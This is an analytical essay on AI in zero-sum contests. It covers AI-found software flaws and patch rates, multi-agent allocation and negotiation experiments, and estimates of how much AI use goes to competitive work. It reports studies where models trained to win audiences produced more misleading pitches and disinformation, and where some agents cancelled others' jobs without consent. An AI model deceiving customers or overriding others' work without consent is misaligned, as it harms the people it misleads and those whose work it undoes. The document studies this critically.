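So far, flaws that AI finds don't seem unusually attractive to attackers. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%.

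### Flaws reported and flaws fixed

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and security researchers access to its models so they can find flaws in software. Anthropic also does its own searches of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The table shows the results Anthropic (2026) had published by 2 November.

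| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings, shows even fewer fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws since then. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) puts the number of flaws reported but not fixed at 4,866. Anthropic's higher total may include fixes for flaws whose details are still secret. Even by that total, maintainers have fixed fewer than one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

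VulnCheck's review also takes the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that others found and fixed the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of the company's own findings. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real. According to the same page, that figure includes flaws that were already known and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, which weakens it as a measure of usefulness.

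The ledger also leaves out flaws that Glasswing's partners, such as Microsoft and Cisco, fix in their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). Companies with paid staff seem to fix flaws much faster. Cyber Daily (2026) reports that Mozilla, another partner, released 61 security fixes for Firefox in February and 423 in April. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026).

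Volunteers have less time to check reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault says that of the 34 Stenberg had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic says that maintainers now get high-quality reports from AI instead of the earlier junk, but that its own capacity to check findings is still the bottleneck. It now lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, which gets reports out faster but shifts the screening work to them.

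Security firms have to sort through AI-written junk as well. Peterson (2026) says in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake demonstrations of well-known flaws are now common on code-sharing sites. VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 demonstrations and write-ups by mid-August, nearly as many as in all of 2025.

### Whether repairs last

In the optimistic view of AI in security, repairing a flaw protects everyone who installs the repair for as long as they use the software, whereas a filter has to be updated as attacks change. If attackers and defenders have similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, and defenders who search first can remove them.

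The number of flaws left in a program depends on how fast new ones appear. Suppose developers add n flaws each month and fix a share f of those already there. The number of flaws settles at n/f, where fixes equal additions. With 10 new flaws a month and 2% fixed, the program has 500. If AI raises the share fixed to 20%, the number falls to 50 and stays there as long as the developers keep searching.

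AI also writes new code. If the developers now add 40 flaws a month, the number of flaws in the program settles at 200 instead of 50, which is still better than 500. But if they have time to fix only 30 a month, the number keeps growing however many the AI finds. The Firefox figures show that a well-staffed team can fix flaws much faster, but not how many remain. A better test would be whether new models find fewer serious flaws in code that hasn't changed since the last search.

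Users also have to install the repairs. Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed once maintainers release a patch, and warns that many users may not have installed it. Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. An adviser at the security firm Recorded Future told Carrier Management (2026) that attackers' average time to exploit a flaw had fallen from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 in 2026.

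Publishing a patch can increase the risk to people who don't install it, because it reveals the flaw to attackers. Google's researchers think AI may be helping attackers exploit patched flaws sooner. Patches are therefore most valuable where updates install automatically.

Companies are also adding AI agents, which give attackers new targets. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites a survey in which 74% of organisations gave agents more access than they needed. The paper models a firm that gives its AI wider access as the AI becomes more capable. If the firm chooses its security spending well, security costs and expected losses total 2√(λθ) − 1 for each unit of AI it uses, where θ is the AI's capability and λ is how costly breaches are. When λ is 4, raising θ from 1 to 4 makes each unit worth 3 more but adds 4 to security costs and expected losses, so the firm uses less AI.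 This result does not hold if the firm can limit what the AI has access to.

Patches also don't protect someone who is tricked into sending money to a stranger. Filters can stop some scam messages, but they lose value as attackers adapt, as in Bono's model. Rao and Reiley's proposal to raise attackers' costs may work for longer. A fraudster who gets past the filter still has to collect the money, and a bank that delays suspicious transfers can stop the payment however well AI wrote the message.

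## Experiments with agents that each serve one party

In the model of the adoption dilemma, both parties end up poorer even though each one's AI does exactly what its principal wants. Researchers have since given real AI agents separate principals and something to compete over. Poor results for a group of such agents would support the model only if they occurred because loyal, capable agents worked against each other, rather than because the agents did their jobs badly.

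### One agent each or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of using AI agents to serve people who share something scarce. In one, a single agent, the coordinator, receives everyone's requests. In the other, each person has their own agent, and the agents can message one another. The experiment used 77 scenarios, usually run 20 times each, and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

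The scenarios come from four simulated settings:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that can't cover all their jobs.
- Four programmers each want a fix to go into shared software before a deadline, and there isn't time to test every fix.
- A clinic is fully booked, so fitting in an urgent patient means moving a routine appointment and finding that patient a new one.
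- A group places a joint food order or travel booking, and one member has a special request, such as ordering only a side dish.

The table shows the results for two Anthropic models. The computing and software figures are the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic figures are the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

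| | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software fixes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the separate agents did. In the computing setting, agents that couldn't message each other did worst, at 7% for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5.

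Much of this loss did not come from agents fighting for their principals. In the computing setting, many agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four took at least one action, compared with only 10% in teams of sixteen. The inactive agents failed their principals by never starting their jobs. The OpenAI and Alibaba agents were more aggressive, cancelling or shrinking other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Yet runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

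The group orders went wrong because messages arrived late. The special request was almost always sent to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of the runs that agent ordered before the request reached it. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents often booked urgent patients for a later day when they should have moved a routine appointment.

The software setting comes closest to the dilemma, because each agent tries to get its own principal's fix included. The coordinator put the more valuable fix first in at least 97% of pairs, while the separate agents did so in 19% to 49%. The gap closed once the agents knew the release manager's priorities and a lead agent dropped the least important fix. Teams then reached 97% of the best possible value, though with only five runs per scenario. One agent had to give up its principal's fix because a manager had the authority to rank the requests,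 and two firms competing for the same customer have no such manager.

Other remedies worked in particular settings. A lead agent improved the computing results at every team size. For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then followed the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% in unchanged reruns. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's separate agents from 71% to 95%. The coordinator reached 84%, but apparently in runs without those instructions. All these remedies require someone who runs the shared system and can set its rules.

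Separate agents also use a lot of computing. In one pass through 74 of the scenarios, Opus 5 agents that could message each other used about 3.4 billion tokens, out of 5.4 billion for all the arrangements.

### Training models to win an audience

A seller's agent has more reason to mislead than an agent sharing a calendar. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win customers, voters or social media users makes it less truthful.

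El and Zou used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, as sellers. The seller wrote two pitches for the same product, based on the product's real description. GPT-4o mini then played 20 customers with different life stories, who each said what they thought and picked a pitch. El and Zou trained the seller on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They did the same with candidates' biographies and news articles, and they instructed the models to stay truthful.

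In the test, the trained and untrained models competed over 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading claims. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
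| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The paper's summary is more dramatic, pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Only the two engagement figures come from the same model trained in the same way. The version of Llama that gained 6.3% in sales had a 5.7% rise in deceptive pitches, and the version of Qwen that produced 22.3% more disinformation gained 2.4 points in votes.

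The 14.0% also amounts to only about three extra pitches in 1,024. When GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times, its count ranged from 18 to 26, so a difference of three could easily be noise. The social media result for Qwen is much firmer, because its false posts rose from 17 to 49. But Llama's false posts fell from about 80 to 57 while it also became more popular.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers and voters described by age, income and similar facts. Deceptive pitches and populist language still increased, but election disinformation was unchanged on average. Training to win can therefore make a model less truthful, but the size of the effect depends on the model, the task and the audience.

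Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, but they didn't buy anything. The simulated customers saw only the two pitches. Real customers can read reviews, return a product or complain to a regulator, which might make lying less profitable.

Those customers also had to choose one pitch, so one seller's gain was always the other's loss. The "sales" figures therefore can't show whether better pitches would enlarge a market. If both sellers trained their models equally well, each would presumably win half the contests again, and customers would hear any extra false claims the training had produced.

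### Agents that bargain with each other

Bargaining is only partly a contest. If a seller would accept $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay $80, a sale at any price in between creates a surplus of $40. The price determines how the two split it. A better agent could take a larger share of the surplus or find deals that a weaker agent would miss.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then negotiated without human help. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In the version whose deals were honored, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two others, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

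For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, when the median price was $12. If both sides upgraded from Haiku to Opus, the two effects would nearly cancel and the price would rise by about 23 cents, as in the adoption dilemma. But people with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Some of those may have been new trades that benefited both sides, and others may have been deals that people with Haiku would otherwise have made.

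People with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as people with the stronger agent did. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. People who can't tell that their agent is losing have less reason to pay for a better one, which could slow the race to upgrade but also let the disadvantage last.

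*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gives clearer evidence that stronger agents increase the total surplus. The study ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The strongest tier of models captured 98.9% of the possible surplus and the weakest tier 91.0%. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

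These figures leave out losses from delay. The agents took three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. At the delay costs used in the experiment, this used up 21% to 34% of the possible surplus. Liang and Xu treat those costs as a stress test. Software can exchange three offers quickly, so the loss in practice may be much smaller.

The stronger model didn't always take more of the surplus. It did among OpenAI's models. With the same seller, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5 mini cut the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%. But Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% when it sold to models from other companies. Instructions about how patient to be mattered far more, accounting for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design explained. A firm can therefore gain by telling its agent to act more patient than the firm is. If both sides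 do this, they may gain nothing and take longer to agree.

Agents can also help people who don't use them. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth different amounts to different players, so trades could benefit both sides. When players could let an AI agent take their turns, groups captured 8.4 percentage points more of the possible surplus than earlier groups without AI. Trades that people proposed themselves also created more surplus in these games than in games where the AI only gave advice.

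The 8.4-point gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the comparison groups came from a previous study. Everyone in a game also had access to the same AI, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one player has a better agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies for inequality between agents: giving everyone a basic agent, and letting agents deal only with others of similar ability. It also argues that agents could reduce the power that online platforms have over their users.

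### Bargains that used to cost too much

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap, people could settle many conflicts by private agreement. A factory could pay its neighbours to put up with some smoke, or they could pay it to install a filter. In practice, finding everyone affected, agreeing on a price and enforcing the deal often costs more than the deal is worth. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that AI agents could remove most of this cost and so free people from many zero-sum fights. *The Coasean Singularity?* also predicts that agents will cut transaction costs dramatically, but says the results will depend on whether agents can work across platforms.

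One of Krier's examples is a delivery truck that takes a short cut through a residential street. Say the short cut saves the driver $2, and the fumes do 15 cents of harm to each of 20 households. The total harm is $3, so the truck should go round. Nobody will spend an evening organising 20 neighbours over $3, but their agents could take seconds to offer the driver $2.50 to go round, and everyone would be better off.

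Krier accepts that the law still has to assign the initial rights. If the residents have a right to clean air, the driver has to pay them $3 to drive through, so he takes another route and pays nothing. If drivers have a right to use the street, the residents pay him to stay away. Other drivers could then plan routes through the street just to collect $2.50 for staying away, a new kind of rent-seeking made possible by easy bargaining.

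In deals that need everyone's consent, one resident can also hold out for a huge payment. Krier proposes that residents privately enter the least they would accept and that software combine the figures into a single offer. He says honesty would then be each resident's best policy, but that depends on the details. Suppose ten homeowners would each accept $10,000 from a developer who is willing to pay $200,000, and they share the payment equally. If one of them claims to need $60,000, the offer rises from $100,000 to $150,000 and each gets $15,000. Exaggerating earns a homeowner more unless it raises the total above what the developer will pay. Krier also proposes taxing people on the prices they claim, which would make exaggerating expensive.

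Imas and Krishnan tested a much simpler version of the idea, in which each agent started with one good and had to barter for another. With 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half got what they wanted. Neither adding a central planner nor letting agents issue IOUs helped much. When they added an exchange with money and prices, every agent succeeded. The test was small, and better models might barter more successfully, but the results suggest that cheap agents also need good market rules.

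A reader of Krier's essay objected that some effort is useful because it shows how much people care or how able they are. The proposals on Freelancer.com stopped showing this once AI could write them.

### When rivalry between advisers helps the user

Krier also expects competition between AI companies to make agents loyal to their users. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen even if every company is biased, as long as the biases offset each other.

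Their example is a doctor who can consult AI advisers made by rival drug companies. Suppose, for illustration, that half of her patients do best on drug A and half on drug B. The right drug gives a health score of 10 and the wrong one gives 6. Each company's goal is the patient's health score, plus 4 if the doctor prescribes its drug or minus 4 if she prescribes its rival's. The average of the two companies' goals then equals the patient's health score.

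If both advisers always recommend their own drug and the doctor listens to company A's, the average health score is 8. Company A gets 12 and company B gets 4. If company B switches to honest advice, the doctor does better with B's adviser and chooses it. The average health score then rises to 10, and company B gets 10 instead of 4.

The general proof works the same way. Suppose the doctor gets less than she would from honest advice. Any company could win her over by offering honest advice, so if none does, every company must be doing at least as well as it would if it did. The average of their payoffs must therefore be at least as high too. But that average equals the doctor's own payoff, which contradicts the assumption. If some weighted average of the companies' goals is within ε of the user's goal in every case, the user gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser would provide.

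Collina and colleagues tested whether such an average is likely to exist by having a model score 1,000 ethical scenarios, then score them again under 100 reworded instructions. The best weighted average of the 100 versions had about 52% less error than the best single version. For film ratings by real people, the reduction was about 71%. But rewording a prompt tends to produce errors in many directions, whereas companies may share a bias. If both drug companies gain whenever the doctor prescribes anything, and some patients need no drug, no average of the companies' goals will match the doctor's.

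The result also assumes that the doctor knows how well each adviser would serve her on average. The people in Project Deal couldn't tell, and El and Zou's simulated customers couldn't check claims. Competition should therefore help most where users can measure results, as a firm can when it tests several coding tools on its own software. Otherwise, it is more likely to reward persuasion.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that when there are many users, a similar guarantee holds for every user if each company can offer each user a different model. A company that has to offer everyone the same model may withhold useful information from all of them to stop a few from acting on it in ways the company dislikes.

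Neither guarantee covers people outside the conversation. For someone in a lawsuit, the best adviser may be the one most likely to beat the other side. Competition between AI companies could give both litigants such an adviser and leave them in the bottom row of the adoption table. Easy bargaining could still help them because both would gain from settling. It would help much less when 200 people apply for one job, since an offer to pay people not to apply would attract more applicants.

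## How large a share of AI use goes to contests

No one has directly measured how much AI use goes to contests. AI companies publish figures on what people ask their models to do, but a request for a product description looks the same whether it will inform new buyers or take a sale from a competitor.

The share of AI use that goes to contests can be measured by spending, computing power, number of tasks, or the value of those tasks to users, and the results can differ widely. Suppose a firm uses AI for 99 routine emails and one brief in a lawsuit. Each email takes one unit of computing and is worth $1 to the firm, while the brief takes 500 units and is worth $1,000. The firm pays $30 for the general chatbot that writes the emails and $20 for the legal tool that writes the brief. The lawsuit then accounts for 1% of the tasks, 40% of the spending, 83% of the computing and 91% of the value,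 though much of that value comes at the expense of the other side.

Most published figures count tasks or conversations rather than computing. Anthropic's June report on how people use Claude (2026) found that a work conversation about building an app typically uses more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while one about explaining something uses about a fifth as many. Tasks from better-paid occupations also tend to use more tokens. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens. If contest work is unusually well paid, its share of computing is probably larger than its share of tasks. However, pay is only a rough guide to token use, since pharmacists' tasks use very few tokens relative to pharmacists' pay.

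### Turner's argument

Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, has made the broadest case that contests will take up a growing part of the economy. In *Capitalism in the age of robots*, Turner (2018) lists work he considers at least partly zero-sum, including cybercrime and the defence against it, lawsuits, tax planning and tax collection, advertising, lobbying and much financial trading. He adds part of higher education, because some students attend a top university mainly to show that they could get in. He doesn't think all this work is worthless.

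In his toy economy, 100 farmers grow 100 units of food. Their productivity then doubles, so 50 can grow the same amount. Of the other 50, 25 become criminals and 25 become police officers. The economy produces no more food than before, and nobody is better off. But national accounts generally leave out crime and value public services at what they cost. If each officer earns one unit, as much as a farmer used to grow, measured output rises from 100 to 125, and productivity per person seems to have grown by 25%.

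Turner expects automation to shift more work into contests. Employment in farming or cleaning falls when machines take over, because people want only so much food and so many clean rooms. But when AI searches for legal precedents, each side may search harder because it has to outdo the other. He thinks there may be no limit to the processing power lawyers will use.

The raffle model leads to a similar result. Suppose an economy spends $80 on making things and $20 on contests, and AI halves the unit cost of both. If people want no more goods than before, production now costs $40, but contests still cost $20 because contestants buy twice as much effort. The share of spending that goes to contests rises from 20% to 33%.

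This depends on what people do with the $40 they save. They could buy other useful things or work less. Turner accepts that more leisure is possible but expects people's desire for status to push them into more competition. In his Project Syndicate column *The Zero-Sum Economy*, he suggests that almost all human work might eventually be zero-sum.

Data on OpenAI's employees give his prediction about lawyers mixed support. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, while the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many. The legal staff of one AI company may also be unusual.

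### How national accounts treat contests

National accounts treat households' spending on contests differently from firms' spending. If a divorcing couple spend $5,000 each on lawyers, the $10,000 counts as household consumption, which is part of GDP. If two companies spend $5,000 each on suing each other, the $10,000 is an intermediate cost, like the flour a bakery buys. The lawyers earn $10,000 and the companies' profits fall by $10,000, so GDP stays the same. If the companies raise their prices to cover the fees, GDP rises in money terms but not after inflation.

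Another Turner column in Project Syndicate, *Is Productivity Growth Becoming Irrelevant?*, attributes part of the slowdown in productivity growth to contests between firms. People who work on these contests add nothing to measured output, so output per worker grows more slowly as their number rises. Contests between households raise GDP without making people better off. GDP growth therefore can't show how much of AI's capability goes to contests.

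Software complicates this further. A monthly fee for a chatbot that writes a firm's ads is an intermediate cost, but ad-ranking software that the firm builds itself is an investment, which counts towards GDP even if the software only takes customers from rivals.

The investment may also lose its value quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between AI companies' models. A leading model's share of revenue there falls by 96% in its first year, while national accountants usually spread the cost of software over three to five years. GDP counts the whole investment without deducting this loss.

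### Older estimates of persuasion, transactions and guarding

Economists have tried to measure kinds of work that overlap with contests. In 1995 Deirdre McCloskey and Arjo Klamer guessed how much of the work in each US occupation consisted of persuading people, and concluded that persuasion made up about a quarter of national income. Some of that persuasion isn't part of a contest, such as when a doctor persuades a patient to take a useful drug.

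In 1986, John Wallis and Douglass North found that the work of arranging and enforcing exchanges, including trade, banking and insurance, grew from about a quarter of US output in 1870 to about half in 1970. Much of this work makes useful trade possible. A wholesaler who finds a buyer for a farmer's apples creates value, even if they then haggle over the price.

Arjun Jayadev and Samuel Bowles estimated that around 2000 about a quarter of the US labour force did *guard labour*, which is work that enforces rules and protects property. Their count includes police, soldiers and supervisors, though supervisors also organise production. The three estimates can't be added together, because the same person, such as a manager, could be counted in all of them.

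In *The Zero-Sum Economy*, Turner calls the zero-sum share "inherently difficult" to measure, because many jobs mix zero-sum and productive work, and even a factory may employ tax accountants. As rough indicators, he notes that about 17.6% of US jobs, with 30% of all pay, were in management and administration, and that finance and business services had grown in 20 years from 15% to 18% of jobs and from 20% to 24% of output. Both groups include a lot of useful work, such as scheduling a factory's deliveries, so these figures are better evidence that sectors where contests are common have grown than of how large the contests are.

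Turner also cites the anthropologist David Graeber, who argued that as much as 30% of work consists of "bullshit jobs" that produce nothing of real value. Turner thinks this partly misses the point, because a charity fundraiser may love her job and do it well, but her work is still zero-sum if she only diverts donations from another charity.

### What people ask AI to do

The best recent data come from AI companies, which use their own models to sort conversations by task. The first five rows of the table combine three Anthropic reports. The August 2025 data come from *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), the November data from a later edition (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), and the February 2026 figure from the March report (Anthropic, 2026). Claude.ai is Anthropic's chat service, and the API lets other firms' software use Claude. The last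 row is from *From Information to Delegation* (2026), a study of how people use AI for financial decisions.

| Kind of work | Share of use | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and other computer work | 35% | Claude.ai, February 2026 |
| Coding and other computer work | 46% | Claude API, November 2025 |
| Office and administrative work | 13% | Claude API, November 2025 |
| Creating marketing materials | 4.7% | Claude API, August 2025 |
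| Business and financial operations | 3% | Claude.ai, August 2025 |
| Financial services | 5.1% | US users' conversations with AI |

Firms also used the API to process business and recruitment data, which made up 1.9% of traffic in August 2025. Sales outreach, such as finding possible customers and drafting emails to them, at least doubled its share of API traffic between November 2025 and February 2026, as did automated trading and market monitoring. These shares may still be small, but we would expect such uses to grow if Turner's argument is right.

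Law seems to be a small category. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) matched a public collection of chatbot conversations to occupations and found less use in legal services than in any other white-collar field. Programming and role-play dominate use on OpenRouter, and *State of AI* (2026) places law and finance among the smaller uses. The table has no row for security because the reports don't treat it as a separate category, and much of it probably counts as coding.

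People use ChatGPT for a different mix of tasks. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that decisions made up 21.6% of US work requests, advice 9.0% and computer tasks only 6.7%. A decision could be about whether to sue a competitor or which pump to install in a well, so the size of this largest category is almost no help in estimating how much use goes to contests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) introduces the data, which divide work into 165 activities. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, they come only from accounts that individuals manage, so they leave out the plans that companies buy for their staff.

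*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) shows that large shares of ChatGPT Enterprise users use it for sales and marketing, legal work, or financial and tax tasks. The share of users who do a task can be much larger than the task's share of messages. If every user sends 50 messages a week and 20% of users ask one legal question each, legal questions make up only 0.4% of messages.

Surveys of firms have a similar problem, because they count a firm that writes one advertisement a month the same as a firm that writes a million. Appel and colleagues cite US Census Bureau figures showing that 9.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in early August 2025, up from 3.7% in autumn 2023. Among US firms using AI, nearly 60% had it in only one to three business functions, according to TechInformed.

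Surveys of workers can check what companies infer from chats. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used a nationally representative survey and found that chat-based measures assign too much use to generic activities that many occupations share. These measures may therefore count a salesperson's request to polish an email to a rival's customer only as writing. The paper also found that in most occupations and tasks fewer than half of workers use AI, so an occupation's size is a poor guide to how much AI its workers use.

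### Why job titles mislead

Speeding up an ad auction and repairing a hospital's appointment system both count as coding. If the hospital's programmer also works on the software that disputes bills with insurers, even that one person's job can't be classified entirely as contest or non-contest work.

Lawyers pose the opposite problem, because people tend to associate them with lawsuits. Suppose a farmer will plant an extra field only if a supermarket promises to buy the crop. A lawyer who drafts a contract that both sides trust helps produce more food. The clause that sets who pays if the harvest fails is closer to zero-sum, but a chatbot may draft it in the same conversation as the rest of the contract.

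People also use AI for work outside their own occupation. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) found that 43.5% of ChatGPT messages about occupation-specific tasks involved a task traditionally done by an occupation other than the user's. The rate was 56% for legal workers and 53% for marketers, according to OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work*. Marketing was also one of the two kinds of work that people in other jobs did most. Estimating AI use for marketing from marketers' use alone would therefore miss marketing by shop owners and engineers, and would include marketers' work on spreadsheets and code.

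*From Information to Delegation* finds the same variety within finance. Americans often ask about improving a credit score or managing payments, while Indian users' investment questions are more about portfolios and trading. Using AI to buy a share just before its price rises brings a gain at someone else's expense, while learning to budget takes nothing from anyone.

### A bounded estimate

One way to estimate this roughly is to multiply each category's share of AI use by a guess at how much of that use is contest, then add the results. Defensive work, such as filtering spam, counts as contest too. McCloskey and Klamer used a similar method for persuasion.

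The table starts from the API figures, since they show how firms build AI into their products and operations. The figures for coding and office work are from November 2025, and the marketing figure, rounded to 5%, is from August. The 3% for finance is from Claude.ai. The 1% for law is a guess based on low legal use elsewhere, and "everything else" is what remains. All the low and high percentages are guesses too.

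| Kind of work | Share of use | Low guess | High guess | Adds at least | Adds at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and computer work | 46% | 5% | 30% | 2.3 | 13.8 |
| Office and administrative | 13% | 10% | 30% | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Marketing | 5% | 20% | 80% | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Business and finance | 3% | 20% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Law | 1% | 30% | 80% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Everything else | 32% | 5% | 15% | 1.6 | 4.8 |
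| Total | 100% | | | 7.1 | 29.1 |

By these guesses, between 7% and 29% of the tasks go to contests. The marketing range is based on the advertising studies, in which the share of sales taken from rivals ran from almost none to about 72%, for statins. Office work includes managing customer accounts, which can mean winning customers from a rival or sending receipts. "Everything else" includes teaching and science, but also sales and management.

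The guess about how much coding counts as contest affects the total most. Raising it from 5% to 30% adds 11.5 percentage points, just over half of the difference between the two totals. Legal work accounts for too little AI use to affect the total much, even though lawyers are prominent in arguments about zero-sum work. Treating all of it as contest would raise the upper total by only 0.2 points.

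The guesses for coding range from 5%, if most software helps people do something they want done, such as booking a train or running a payroll, to 30%, if a lot of it serves advertising, trading, security or efforts to win customers from similar products. Researchers could narrow this range by asking a random sample of programmers what their last AI-assisted change was for, and whether their firm would have wanted it if its competitors had changed nothing.

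AI development itself is hard to classify, because new models take revenue from rivals but also benefit buyers. About 5% of API traffic in August 2025 went to building and testing AI systems. When a model loses revenue share on OpenRouter, about four-fifths of the loss goes to newer models from rival companies. Zhang and colleagues estimate that for every $4 a new model is worth to its buyers beyond what they pay, rivals lose $3. Everyone other than the model's developer therefore gains $1 overall, which implies that companies invest too little in new models. The estimate rests on simplifying assumptions about demand and prices, but it shows how an activity can take most of its revenue from rivals without being wasteful.

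The estimate also depends on which company's users are counted. If coding made up 7% of use, roughly the share of computer tasks in ChatGPT's US work requests, and the difference went to "everything else", the range would be 7% to 23%. The upper figure falls because the high guess for coding is twice that for "everything else".

These figures cover only what people and firms send to language models hosted by AI companies. They leave out the systems Meta uses to rank ads, the models trading firms train on their own chips, and any free models that spammers run on home computers.

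Such systems matter most when the share is measured by computing power. Suppose ad-ranking and trading systems use 10% to 30% of the computing that runs AI, and 20% to 80% of their work goes to contests. If contest tasks elsewhere use an average amount of computing, the total share is 0.9 × 7.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 8%, at the low end and 0.7 × 29.1% + 0.3 × 80%, or about 44%, at the high end. Both ranges are also guesses, but companies could replace the first with a real figure by publishing how they divide their computing.

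The shares of spending and value are even harder to estimate. Subscription fees don't show which tasks the customer cared about, and the most valuable use may be a single brief or trade.

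## What counts as beneficial behaviour in a contest

AI companies want people to see their systems as beneficial. When a system helps one side of a contest, it usually harms the other side and often adds to the work of whoever judges between them. A company therefore needs a standard for how much of that harm its systems may cause.

### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, which concerns only the operator's goals, from social alignment, which concerns everyone the system affects.

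In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Ted builds software to screen résumés and leaves out the applicants' race because he wants unbiased decisions. The software infers race from names, addresses and universities, and its decisions are biased anyway. Ted didn't want this, so direct alignment has failed. In another example, Mark builds a system that recommends posts to keep people on a social network. He learns that the system increases political polarisation, but he doesn't change it. The system does what Mark wants but harms society, so it has direct alignment without social alignment. If the polarisation had dismayed Mark, Korinek and Balwit would count the same software as a failure of direct alignment.

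An *externality* is an effect on people who neither agreed to it nor were compensated for it. Contests create many externalities, but Korinek and Balwit don't treat all of them as misalignment. When two companies use AI to compete for customers, each harms the other, but society allows this as long as consumers benefit and the companies obey the law. Korinek and Balwit therefore call such AI systems socially aligned at the national level.

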